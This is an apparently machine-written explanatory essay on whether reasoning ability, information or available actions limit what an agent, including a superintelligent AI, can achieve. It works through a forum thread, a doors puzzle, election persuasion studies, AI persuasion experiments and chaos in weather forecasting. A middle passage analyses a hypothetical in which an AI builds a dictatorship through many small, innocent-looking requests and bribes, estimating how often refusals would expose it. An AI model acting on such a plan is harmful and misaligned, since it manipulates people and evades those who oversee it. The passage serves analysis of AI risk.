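# Does raw intelligence set the limit on what an agent can achieve?

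## The claim and the terms it depends on

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a dog or a chess program. How much an agent achieves depends on how well it reasons, what it can find out and what it is able to do. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much each of these matters. The disagreement matters most in discussions of superintelligence, a hypothetical system that reasons far better than any human in nearly every field. Such a system could do things that no person or government can do now if reasoning is the main limit on achievement, but it would often get stuck roughly where clever humans do if the main limit is information, materials, time or people's consent.

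On 27 January 2021, a user called George3d6 asked on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the early argument about the risks of advanced AI, whether anybody there had made the case that technology advances mainly as fast as material constraints allow. George3d6 suspected that resources, including labour and electrical power, limit people's control over the material world more than reason does. On this view, when technology leaps ahead, it is usually because somebody was lucky enough to experiment in the right direction, and later generations decide that this person was smarter. This was a hunch that George3d6 had tried a few times to defend from history, but the work was tedious. Later in the discussion, George3d6 admitted to having no way of testing one reading of history against another.

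The bluntest reply was that reason is by far the main bottleneck. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits the result, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. One of this commenter's examples was reselling. Anyone can pick a product on the wholesale site Alibaba, build an attractive website and have the supplier ship directly to the buyer. The seller faces no physical obstacle and lacks only a good theory of what consumers want.

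A sceptic who had tried it replied with a calculation. Suppose one product in a hundred sells at three times its cost and the rest do not sell at all. A seller who stocks all hundred gets back 3 for every 100 spent, a loss of 97% (the sceptic wrote 98%). The one success looks like good judgement afterwards because the people who failed do not make videos about it. Trying to sell a product may also be the only way to learn whether it will sell, in which case the seller could not have reasoned out a better theory of consumers beforehand.

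Another commenter in the LessWrong thread complained that accounts of AI danger tend to use "intelligence" as "a shorthand for good at literally anything". A computer can act physically only through machines that someone has connected to it, so these accounts usually have the AI persuade people to do the physical work. The commenter thought this skipped a step, and doubted that terrorist organisations stay small because their recruiters are not smart enough. Somebody replied that "intelligence" pretty much means being good at anything. The response to that reply gave the general form of the claim, which is that an agent's effectiveness depends on its ability to act on information as well as its ability to acquire and process it. For example, a campaigner may know that tall candidates do better but be unable to make their candidate taller.

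### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The reply about what the word means has respectable backing. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave the definition a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, with totals capped at 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The formula does not include how the agent earns its reward.

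In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out which steps lead to a goal).

The claim that an agent could become far more intelligent and achieve hardly anything more is false under Legg and Hutter's definition, because there becoming more intelligent means achieving more. Under Bostrom's definition, the claim may be true in some situations and false in others, so each situation has to be examined.

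Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, Υ, is a weighted sum over environments, so an agent with a higher total may still do no better than a lower-scoring one in some particular environment. Each environment also fixes what the agent can observe and do. Even the highest-scoring agent possible, Hutter's theoretical AIXI, which no computer can run, can achieve only what those observations and actions allow. The formalism therefore includes the kind of limits the sceptics describe, and readers miss them only when someone quotes the verbal definition without the formula.

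The main problem arises when an argument starts with one meaning of "intelligence" and ends with the other. For example, someone might show that a machine predicts and plans well, then conclude that it will achieve its goals because it is very intelligent and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. The conclusion may be true, but the argument doesn't support it. Using separate terms helps prevent this mistake. *Reasoning ability*, also called "raw intelligence", is how well an agent draws conclusions and chooses among actions, given what it knows. *General capability* is the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of situations, whatever produces that ability. *Effectiveness* is how far an agent achieves its goals in its actual situation.

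Reasoning ability is arguably not a single thing either, but its parts are related closely enough to make it a usable rough quantity for people. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, correlate at 0.72. Squaring that gives 0.52, so about half of the variation in one score goes along with variation in the other. Yet the essay also reports that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test, a score that about one person in a hundred reaches. Test scores don't help with the question of effectiveness, because exams deliberately give every candidate the same information and available actions, so differences in scores mostly reflect differences between the candidates.

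Outside the examination hall the other ingredients vary a great deal, and George3d6's "reason" included some of them. Another answer in the thread separated them. The first is the intelligence of individual engineers, which the commenter took to be well above average among the productive ones. The second is ideas that somebody had to have first, such as running controlled trials, which changed the medicines a society can develop. The third is institutions, since a badly run organisation will innovate less than a well-run one with the same resources. A doctor today who runs a controlled trial need not reason any better than a doctor of 1700, because she has inherited the method. If her success counts as a triumph of "reason", it is evidence about general capability, and it shows little about what greater reasoning ability would have done for the doctor of 1700.

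### What a perfect reasoner could get

The claim that raw intelligence sets the limit means that an agent would achieve a good deal more if its reasoning improved while its information and options stayed the same. The opposite view is that something else sets the limit, so the same improvement would change little.

To tell which answer fits a given case, it helps to know how well a flawless reasoner would do there. Call that the ceiling. An agent's *available actions* are the things it can do from where it stands, whether or not it has thought of them. A *policy* is a rule that picks one of those actions for every observation the agent might make. The ceiling is the result of the best policy:

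ceiling = max over all policies π of E[result | π]

The E stands for expected value, the average over everything the agent cannot know in advance. An agent can exceed the ceiling on one occasion by luck, but no agent can expect to exceed it, however well it thinks.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind any of four doors, and a player may open one. A perfect reasoner with no clue wins 25% of the time, the same as a child who points at random. A clue that rules out two doors raises the best possible win rate to 50%. If the reasoner instead knows where the prize is but two of the four doors are locked, the best possible win rate is also 50%, because the prize is behind a locked door half the time. To win more often, the player with the clue needs more information, while the player facing locked doors needs a key.

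All the combinations fit in a table, on the assumption that the clue excludes two of the three empty doors at random.

| What the player knows | One door opens | Two doors open | Three doors open | Four doors open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two doors are empty | 25% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Where the prize is | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Extra keys don't help a player who knows nothing, so the top row of the table stays at 25% however many doors the player can open. Knowledge doesn't help a player who can open only one door. In the middle of the table, a player who has ruled out two doors and can open two would gain from either a better clue or another key. Calling one input "the bottleneck" is therefore fair only at the edges of the table, and it oversimplifies the cases where both inputs help.

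Every figure in the table assumes perfect reasoning, so the table has no row or column for it. A player who reasons badly wins less often than the table shows. For example, a player who knows where the prize is and has four working doors but picks at random wins 25% of the time instead of 100%, entirely because of bad reasoning.

So far the game supports the sceptical claim, because nothing in it changes. Suppose instead that the player who knows where the prize is, and has two doors that open, searches the room before choosing and finds the key to a third door. The ceiling rises from 50% to 75% without any outside help. A better reasoner would have thought to search sooner and looked in likelier places. The main reply to the sceptical claim is therefore that reasoning can find new information and new actions, so the ceiling moves over time, and an agent that seems constrained today may have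 found a way past its constraints by next year.

The strength of the reply depends on the kind of key. If the key was under the carpet all along, the player could always have searched for it, so the true ceiling over a longer period was never 50%, and the sceptic measured it over too short a period. But a locksmith may have to cut the key, which takes a day and costs money, or the player may be able to make it only after forty failed attempts. A better reasoner would then waste fewer attempts but still have to wait for the locksmith. There may also be no key. Both sides can accept all of this. They disagree about how many of the world's locked doors are of each kind, and the game cannot settle that.

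The defender of reason in the thread made the same idea quantitative, calling a problem "bottlenecked by reason" if some amount N of reasoning ability would be enough to solve it with the resources now available. The commenter believed that such an N exists for most problems in the developed world today, but said that it might be very large, with smaller increases lost in the noise of events. The commenter granted that reasoning stops being useful to someone who already draws every conclusion the evidence supports, but called that bar "monstrously high" and said no human comes near it.

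This is a different test from asking whether somewhat better reasoning would help somewhat, and a problem can pass only one of them. A mind far beyond any person may solve a problem on which a person ten IQ points cleverer does no better. The position is therefore consistent but hard to check, since we can learn little from evidence about existing people about an N that none of them reaches. The ceiling gives at least a partial check. If it is below what solving the problem requires, as it is for the player with no clue and no means of getting one, N does not exist.

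### The animal without thumbs

*Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the ceiling. Noughts and crosses has none, because any attentive adult can play perfectly. Go had plenty, because computer programs beat the best professionals even after centuries of professional study. The sceptic's argument depends on headroom being small in most tasks that matter. A commenter in the LessWrong thread argued that it is, starting from the behaviour of a pet.

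The animal has no thumbs, cannot speak and lacks the right kind of eyes for handling tools. At each moment it has a finite set of possible movements, and its brain has to pick one that serves its goals. It may choose imperfectly, jumping in not quite the best direction when startled or missing a better way to gather food. But if its actions are already 95% as good as the best ones available, the largest brain imaginable could add only the remaining 5%. The commenter extended this to people, arguing that a cleverer caveman would have done only a little better than his rivals, because disease and luck decided so much. Even an infinitely intelligent caveman could only choose the best action that a caveman's knowledge allowed.

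The logic is sound, but the 95% is an assumption that nobody in the thread tested. If the animal's usual actions were only 30% as good as the best, the same reasoning would leave room for the result to more than triple. A second weakness is that the commenter later describes a machine a million times smarter as one that picks the 99th-percentile action where humans pick the 95th, which is different from humans' actions being 95% as good. If the values of the possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the 95th-percentile action is worth about 125 and the 99th about 135, a gain of 8%. But if values follow a power law, as the returns on inventions or new companies may, a few actions are worth far more than the rest. With an exponent of 1, the 99th-percentile action is worth five times the 95th. The bell curve probably fits the pet's actions, since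 no leap off the sofa is a thousand times better than another, but it is much less obvious that it fits an inventor's.

Other commenters disputed the idea that the set of actions is fixed. One pointed out that even moderate differences in intelligence between dogs seem to lead to tool use and better communication with humans. A dog that can show its owner it wants the door open can get through a door it couldn't open itself. The objection is stronger for humans, since anyone with language, a computer and a programming language can produce an astronomical number of different outputs. In theory, this commenter wrote, a person could write a program tonight that makes billions on the stock market tomorrow.

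The reply was that such a program probably exists but nobody is in a position to choose it. Anyone with a keyboard could type it, but the would-be trader lacks the information to tell it apart from the countless programs that lose money. On this view, the objection about actions is correct, but the trader is still limited by information. This is the top row of the table, where an agent has many available actions and no information about which to choose. Language and computers give people many actions that animals lack, but they do not by themselves provide the information needed to choose among them.

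The objector answered that one could build a mind as far above human traders as the Go programs are above human players, and that it would not need years of life to learn the trade. But a Go program sees the whole board and can easily play millions of practice games against itself, whereas a trader can't see most of what moves a market and gets each day's prices only once. The two commenters went on to argue about a peasant in Russia in 1900 who somehow had such a mind. The sceptic thought the peasant would only improve the ploughing a little, because a single lifetime on one farm supplies too few observations to do more. The objector thought he would work out how to make artificial fertiliser from household materials, get rich, and go on to develop world-changing weapons. The sceptic asked how he would know any chemistry. Their underlying disagreement was about how much a reasoner can infer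 from very few observations, and they also argued about whether one could derive relativity from a short video.

None of this depends on human reasoning being near the best possible, and there are good reasons to think it is not. AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI risk, lists several. Evolution cannot plan ahead, and humans are the first generally intelligent design that worked. A human head has to fit through the birth canal, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Signals in a computer can travel millions of times faster than signals in a brain. AISafety.info also considers the view that human success is limited by something other than intelligence, perhaps determination or courage, and replies that developers can optimise those traits in a machine by the same processes. That seems a fair answer about courage, which is a trait of the agent's mind, like reasoning. But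 it does not cover the thumbs, the missing clue or the locked door, which are not traits of the mind. The list shows that reasoning could be much better than ours, but not how much room for improvement a given task has. In some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, there can be none.

Some of the advantages people expect of AI don't depend on better reasoning. One commenter thought the real power of AI would come from machines that never sleep or get bored, can be copied repeatedly, and share data without quarrelling. AISafety.info likewise compares an advanced system to a hive of thousands or millions of geniuses, though one that still could not solve every problem. A thousand copies can watch a thousand places and try a thousand options at once, even if each copy chooses no better than a competent person would. A sceptic about raw intelligence has no reason to deny these gains in information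 and available actions.

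## An election campaign whose candidate cannot grow taller

The campaigner in the LessWrong thread knows something relevant about elections but can't use it to win votes. Suppose voters favour tall candidates, and her candidate is 168 cm tall while his opponent is 188 cm. Knowing this improves her forecast, because she should expect somewhat fewer votes, but it doesn't improve the result, because the best leaflet, speech and advertising budget are the same as before.

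Decision theorists would say that the fact has no *value of information* for her. That value is the result an agent can expect if it learns a fact before choosing, minus the result it can expect if it has to choose without the fact:

value of information = E[max over actions a of E(result | a, fact)] − max over actions a of E(result | a)

The outer E averages over what the fact might turn out to be. If the same action is best in every case, the two terms are equal and knowing the fact is worth nothing to the agent, however strongly the fact affects the result.

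For this condition to hold, it isn't enough that the candidate's height is fixed. A campaign that knows height matters could still use that knowledge, for example by asking for a seated debate. American campaigns have tried such things. When George Bush debated the much shorter Michael Dukakis on television in 1988, a ramp made them look closer in height. Stulp, Buunk and colleagues (2012), in *Tall claims?*, a study of the heights of American presidents, doubt that the ramp helped. When Dukakis stepped down at the end to shake Bush's hand, the difference seemed even greater.

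### What height is worth

The premise that taller candidates tend to win also needs checking, because popular versions of it rest on hand-picked elections. One book reported that the taller candidate won 80% of the presidential elections from 1904 to 1980. A newspaper columnist replied with a similar statistic, that the candidate with the longer surname won the popular vote in 20 of the 22 elections from 1876 to 1960.

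Stulp and colleagues looked at all 56 elections between 1789 and 2008, then dropped 11 in which the heights were unknown or equal or the president had no real opponent. The taller candidate won 26 of the remaining 45, or 58%. Chance alone would give about 21, slightly under half, because a few of these elections had more than two candidates. When the researchers simulated 10,000 sets of 45 elections with random winners, the tallest candidate won 26 or more in 1,142 of the sets, so the real record could easily be luck.

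Height has a clearer effect on votes than on who becomes president. The taller candidate won the popular vote in 28 of 42 elections (67%), which only 97 of 10,000 random sets matched. The president's height relative to the runner-up's also accounted for about 15% of the variation in the president's share of their combined vote. The two results can differ because American presidents win office through the electoral college rather than the popular vote. In all four elections where the winner of the popular vote lost, the shorter man became president. Shorter presidents also tended to win narrowly and taller ones by large margins.

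So taller candidates tend to get more votes, but the evidence that they are more likely to win is weak. Forty-five elections are also too few to rule out a modest effect. The correlation between height and votes doesn't show that height causes people to vote for a candidate. People tend to overestimate the height of politicians they like. Before the 1960 election, 68% of those who planned to vote for Kennedy thought he was taller than Nixon, compared with 47% of those who planned to vote for Nixon. Old records of losing candidates' heights may contain the same bias, although Stulp and colleagues point out that the correlation is stronger in recent elections, where the measurements are better.

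They also found that presidents and the candidates they beat were both, on average, about 7 cm taller than white soldiers born around the same time. That difference is much larger than the one between winners and losers. So most of the selection for height seems to happen before the general election, perhaps when politicians run for governor or senator, and both parties usually nominate somebody tall.

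### What the campaign can change

In the last months of a race, a candidate can't change her height, her age or who already holds the office, and a challenger can do nothing about the economy. The campaign chooses its message, which voters to contact and how to spend its money. The candidate has partial control over her positions, since she can announce a new one but can't erase her record.

The best evidence on contact and advertising comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), which pooled 40 field experiments in which campaigns reached some voters and not others by mail, phone, visits or advertisements. For contact within two months of a general election, the average effect on vote choice was 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one voter persuaded in 800, or about one in 175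 at the top of that interval.

Few of those experiments measured face-to-face contact precisely, so Kalla and Broockman ran nine more studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. In the randomised experiments, the organisation first recruited voters by mail for an online survey. Canvassers then gave a political message to some of the people who opened the door and a placebo message to the rest, and later surveys compared how the two groups meant to vote. Within two months of the 2016 election, the effect was −0.005 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, give or take two points.

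The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, so bad canvassing doesn't explain this. Kalla and Broockman argue that general elections differ because voters have a party label to go by and, by the autumn, have already heard the arguments they care to remember. Contact more than two months before election day did seem to move voters when researchers surveyed them straight away, but the effect had gone in the experiments that surveyed them again nearer the election.

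One promising exception was Working America, which used experiments early in the 2016 race to find groups of voters who responded to its message, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman estimate that in one state this brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. The estimate rests on stronger assumptions than the randomised experiments do. If it is right, the campaign gained by learning which voters to target, and it had to knock on a lot of doors to learn this because these voters were hard to predict beforehand.

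Campaigns may still matter despite these results. The experiments didn't test the candidates' quality, their positions or the overall message, and contact can raise turnout even when it persuades nobody. In North Carolina, Working America's visits raised turnout by nearly two points. The experiments also measured the average effect of what human campaigns tried, not the best effect possible. If every campaign sends dull leaflets, an experiment on leaflets will find nothing, even though a brilliant campaigner might do better.

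### The candidate's problem and the party's

Invented numbers can illustrate how much good choices could be worth. Suppose polls and past results give a candidate an expected 48% of the two-party vote, and the actual share follows a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of 3 points. She wins if her share is above 50%. Suppose also that perfect campaign choices would add one point to her expected share, and that the party could instead have nominated someone expected to get 51%.

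| Nominee and campaign | Expected share | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Original candidate, ordinary campaign | 48% | 25% |
| Original candidate, perfect campaign | 49% | 37% |
| Other nominee, ordinary campaign | 51% | 63% |
| Other nominee, perfect campaign | 52% | 75% |

One extra point of the vote raises the chance of winning by 12 percentage points here only because the race is close. For a candidate expected to get 40%, it would raise the chance from about one in 2,300 to one in 740. Assuming a full point is also generous if the campaign can only improve its contact with voters. At Kalla and Broockman's average effect of 0.13 points, contacting every voter would raise the original candidate's chance from 25% to about 27%.

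In this example, replacing the nominee helps more than perfect campaigning would, and it takes no great insight. The original candidate can't use that option because she wants to win herself. The party can, if it acts before the nomination and its members agree. Her height therefore limits her much more than it limits the party. An interest group that cares about a single law has even more options. It could support either party's candidate, lobby whoever wins or, in some states, put the question directly to voters. Kalla and Broockman's pooled effect for ballot measures, which carry no party labels, was 3.2 points, far above their figure for general elections.

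The most common reply to the tall-candidate example is that an agent that finds one route blocked can take another to the same goal, and that broader goals have more routes. Adding options can never lower the best expected result, but it raises that result only if a new option beats the best old one, and other people may already have used up the good ones. Parties have been nominating tall men for two centuries, intentionally or not, so a party that tried to exploit voters' preference for height today would find that its rival already had a tall candidate.

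The reply also doesn't show that an agent finds the other route by reasoning better. People in politics already know that a party can choose another nominee. The usual obstacles are that the candidate has supporters, the rules set a deadline and the alternatives have faults of their own.

### How far chatbots move opinions

Human campaigners may be poor persuaders, in which case their results are weak evidence of what a better one could achieve. Experiments with AI chatbots now provide some evidence. In the largest set, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in Science, nearly 77,000 people held more than 91,000 conversations about 707 political issues with 19 language models, the systems that chatbots run on. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a tenfold increase in a model's computing power was associated with about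 1.6 percentage points more persuasion. If that trend held, adding 8 points through computing power alone would take a hundred-thousandfold increase. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the most persuasive bots gave the most information and also the most misinformation.

Those conversations were about issues, but Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied support for candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, yet they shifted preferences more than video advertisements typically do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

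None of that compares an AI with a skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison in four experiments, with 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, typed back and forth with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The control group talked with a chatbot about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

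In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching. They had been able to practise against the AI that beat them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
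| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

No individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI average, so the AI's lead seems real. But the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI's replies about as short and as slow as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

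The AI's advantage in these conversations thus came mostly from delivering more material in the time. That is a gain in general capability, and it matters to a campaign whatever its cause, but it isn't evidence that the AI chose its words better than a champion debater did. Both may have fallen far short of the most persuasive 50 words anyone could write, and comparing them with each other doesn't measure how far.

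### From a paid conversation to a vote

Changing what people say about a policy is different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral conversation, a persuasive one raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

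Much of the effect on signing came from people who already sympathised with the cause, while the effect on attitudes came mainly from people who didn't. A campaign could use the first effect to turn out its supporters, but it would need something more like the second to win over its opponent's voters.

The AI studies seem to conflict with Kalla and Broockman's near-zero average, particularly the American one, which moved supporters of Trump and Harris toward the other candidate during the 2024 race. This may be partly because a long reply full of facts persuades better than a leaflet, and probably also because the researchers had people's attention. The petition signers were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be the main bottleneck for this kind of persuasion. Participants in the candidate experiments also knew that the AI would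 try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. Knowing this could have weakened the effect by putting some people on their guard, or strengthened it by leaving only those who were willing to listen.

The gain from a persuasive chatbot also depends on how many voters will talk to it. Suppose a conversation wins over 10 voters in every 100, a third of them stay persuaded until election day, and the campaign gets 3% of the electorate to have the conversation. The gain in vote share is 10 × 1/3 × 0.03, or 0.1 points, which is about what campaigns already get from mail and visits. To gain the full point in the earlier example, the campaign would have to reach 30% of the electorate. A rival with the same chatbot could also win some of those voters back. A more persuasive AI would win over more of the voters it talks to, but the campaign's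 problem in this example is getting enough voters to have the conversation.

A clever campaigner might work out how to reach more people. But a company that runs a popular chatbot would already have an audience that no ordinary campaign has, because many people talk to chatbots every week without anyone paying them to. That advantage would come from owning the chatbot, and a better reasoner without one would still have to find listeners.

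### Bodies and small requests

The commenter who gave the tall-candidate example also applied it to machines. People are more inclined to trust another person, so some of a human's persuasiveness comes from having a body. In the film *Ex Machina*, a robot manipulates a man partly by looking like an attractive woman. An AI could work out that such a body would help but still not have one if nobody knows how to build it.

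The experiments above don't settle this, because the humans had to type too. In a fundraising experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found the AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children. Canvassers usually also use their faces and voices, which they couldn't do in a text conversation. The AI's success shows that an agent can persuade in writing without a body, but the experiment didn't measure what a body adds.

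In one general-election experiment in Kalla and Broockman's collection, visits from the candidate in person raised support by an estimated 20.7 points, against 5.1 for a leaflet left at the door. This is only a hint that presence matters, because the intervals are so wide (0.3 to 41 points for the visits) that the real difference could be small. Still, a voter may well react to the fact that the candidate bothered to come, and no wording on a leaflet can supply that.

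Another commenter replied that an AI wouldn't need to be very persuasive, because many people were working from home in 2021, when the thread appeared, and already took instructions from a computer. The sceptics answered that this works for ordinary tasks but gets harder the more a person stands to lose by complying. Few people will knowingly join the terrorist group ISIS, for example, but getting someone to click on a link that installs ransomware is much easier, and the ransom can fund ISIS. An agent that wants people to do something that would cause them a serious loss must therefore either be extremely persuasive or hide the loss from them.

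The defender of AI's reach proposed splitting the large request into many small ones. The AI might recommend a way to make money that is really the first of 100 steps, offer board members large salaries for their votes, or supply a police force with software that tells officers where to patrol. Nobody involved would think they were helping to set up a dictatorship, and the AI could make hundreds of thousands of such requests at once. Like the party, the AI would replace a blocked route with another, in this case one made of small steps.

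When a plan needs other people's agreement, its success depends on whether the agent can ask someone else after a refusal. Suppose the plan has 100 steps and each step needs one person to say yes. If the agent can ask only one person per step, and 95% of people agree, the whole plan succeeds 0.6% of the time. If the agent can keep asking, it eventually gets a yes at every step even when only 20% of people agree, after about five requests per step, or 500 in total.

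But those 500 requests include about 400 refusals. If one refusal in a hundred leads to a report that stops the plan, the plan has about a 2% chance of getting through. If it is one in 10,000, the chance is about 96%. The disagreement in the thread is largely about that rate, which depends on whether small requests look innocent and whether anybody compares them. Intelligence helps here, because a better reasoner could make each request look more ordinary. It would also need the means to make the requests, such as the money to offer a board member a million-dollar salary.

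The petition experiments are the closest thing to evidence on small requests, and they support the first half of the argument because a short conversation did get many more people to do something easy. They provide much less evidence on the second half, because each signature was a complete act for a cause that the signer could see, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues leave open whether the effects would extend to acts with higher stakes.

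## Pinball and the weather

The campaigner knew something about voters but had no way to act on it. Other agents have plenty of actions but can't find out which will work, because they are dealing with a chaotic system. In such a system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until long-range prediction fails.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos puts a low ceiling on performance at some tasks, even for a reasoner with unlimited memory and computing power. The essay introduces an investigation for AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI. They are answering Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that a sufficiently vast intellect could work out the whole future if it knew every force and the position of every object at one instant. That would require exact knowledge of the present, but real instruments have limited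 precision. In a chaotic system, approximate measurements allow approximate predictions only for a while.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster knows the laws of a system exactly, calculates without mistakes and measures the starting state with a small error ε. After time t the error is about ε · e^(λt), where λ (the Lyapunov exponent) is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate:

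ε · e^(λT) = Δ, so T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε)

The forecaster can extend the horizon T by measuring more precisely or by accepting a larger error in the forecast, but T grows only logarithmically with precision or allowed error. Doubling the precision adds (ln 2)/λ to T, and adding the same amount again takes another doubling. Better reasoning doesn't extend T, because the formula already assumes perfect reasoning.

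The investigation's worked example is a simplified pinball table with no slope and no friction. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, form a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The player wants the ball to keep bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

Two balls travel side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance d apart. They strike its curved edge at slightly different points, where the surface faces directions that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the separation by at least five.

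A ball that is 2 cm off course can miss a disk it should have hit in the middle, so 2 cm is a reasonable limit for Δ. The horizon is then ln(Δ/ε)/ln 5 bounces.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about the width of an atom) | 11.9 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it, and each thousandfold improvement buys about 4.3 more bounces.

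The investigation's headline limit of 12 bounces assumes that no one could achieve precision finer than the width of an atom. That seems too strict. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle alone would let someone place an 80-gram ball to within roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, although no real disk has an edge that smooth. But the difference matters little because the number of bounces grows only logarithmically with precision, so a starting position ten million times more precise would still give only about 22.

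Heninger and Johnson point out that people can often still predict the statistics of chaotic motion, such as that July will be warmer than January. They add that a superintelligence could be better at this than we are. But even the statistics can be impossible to predict if they drift unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started.

### Two weeks of weather

Heninger and Johnson put the practical limit for weather forecasts at about ten days, after which a simulation does worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. The classical theoretical limit is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. People usually credit the two-week limit to the meteorologist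 Edward Lorenz, whose "butterfly effect" became the standard explanation for it.

The explanation is that errors in small features of the weather grow very fast and then spread to larger ones. If so, the formula above overstates the benefit of better measurement, because it assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. As an invented example, suppose the first big improvement in measurement extends the forecast by eight days, the next by four, the next by two, and so on. The total gain never reaches 16 days, however good the instruments become. A pinball player can always predict a few more bounces by measuring more precisely, at least until physics makes greater precision impossible, but a forecaster in this situation can't predict beyond a fixed number of days.

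Later studies have changed the estimated limit only modestly. According to one study that Vonich and Hakim cite, cutting errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of their current size would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Detailed simulations have put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Averaging many forecasts keeps some skill up to about 23 days, because the random errors partly cancel.

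Vonich and Hakim then tried to beat the limit with GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from several decades of past weather. It takes in the state of the atmosphere at two times, six hours apart, predicts the state six hours later, and uses its own output as input for the next step. They began each forecast from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. They compared the forecast with what had happened and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. They adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error and repeated the process many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer and longer ones.

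They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average and by 77% in the worst case. For 61 of the starting times they extended the procedure to 32 days. These forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for practical skill until day 27.5 and retained some detectable skill until day 33. Ordinary GraphCast forecasts, which began from the unadjusted ERA5 data, had as much error after 5 days as the adjusted ones had after 15.

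GraphCast was the same in both sets of forecasts, and the adjustments to its starting state were about as large as the errors that weather services typically make when they estimate the current state of the atmosphere. So a better starting state seems to have roughly doubled how far ahead it could forecast well, which suggests that missing information had limited the forecasts. But the researchers found that starting state by using the weather of the following weeks, which no forecaster has in advance. The experiment shows that a starting state exists from which GraphCast forecasts well for a month, but not that anyone could find it in time to use it.

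Vonich and Hakim averaged all 732 adjustments and found a consistent pattern, mostly a stronger Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other evidence also suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. A forecaster could apply a fixed correction of this kind without hindsight, but adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the gain came from adjustments specific to each day. A better reasoner might infer some of those from the observations available at the time, but nobody knows how much of the gain that would capture.

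It would also need great precision. In a test that compared nearly identical starting states, GraphCast's errors doubled about once a day after the first few days. At that rate, an error grows about a billionfold in 30 days. The researchers had to store their numbers in a more precise format to optimise beyond 14 days, because longer forecasts required finer and finer adjustments.

### What the adjustments corrected

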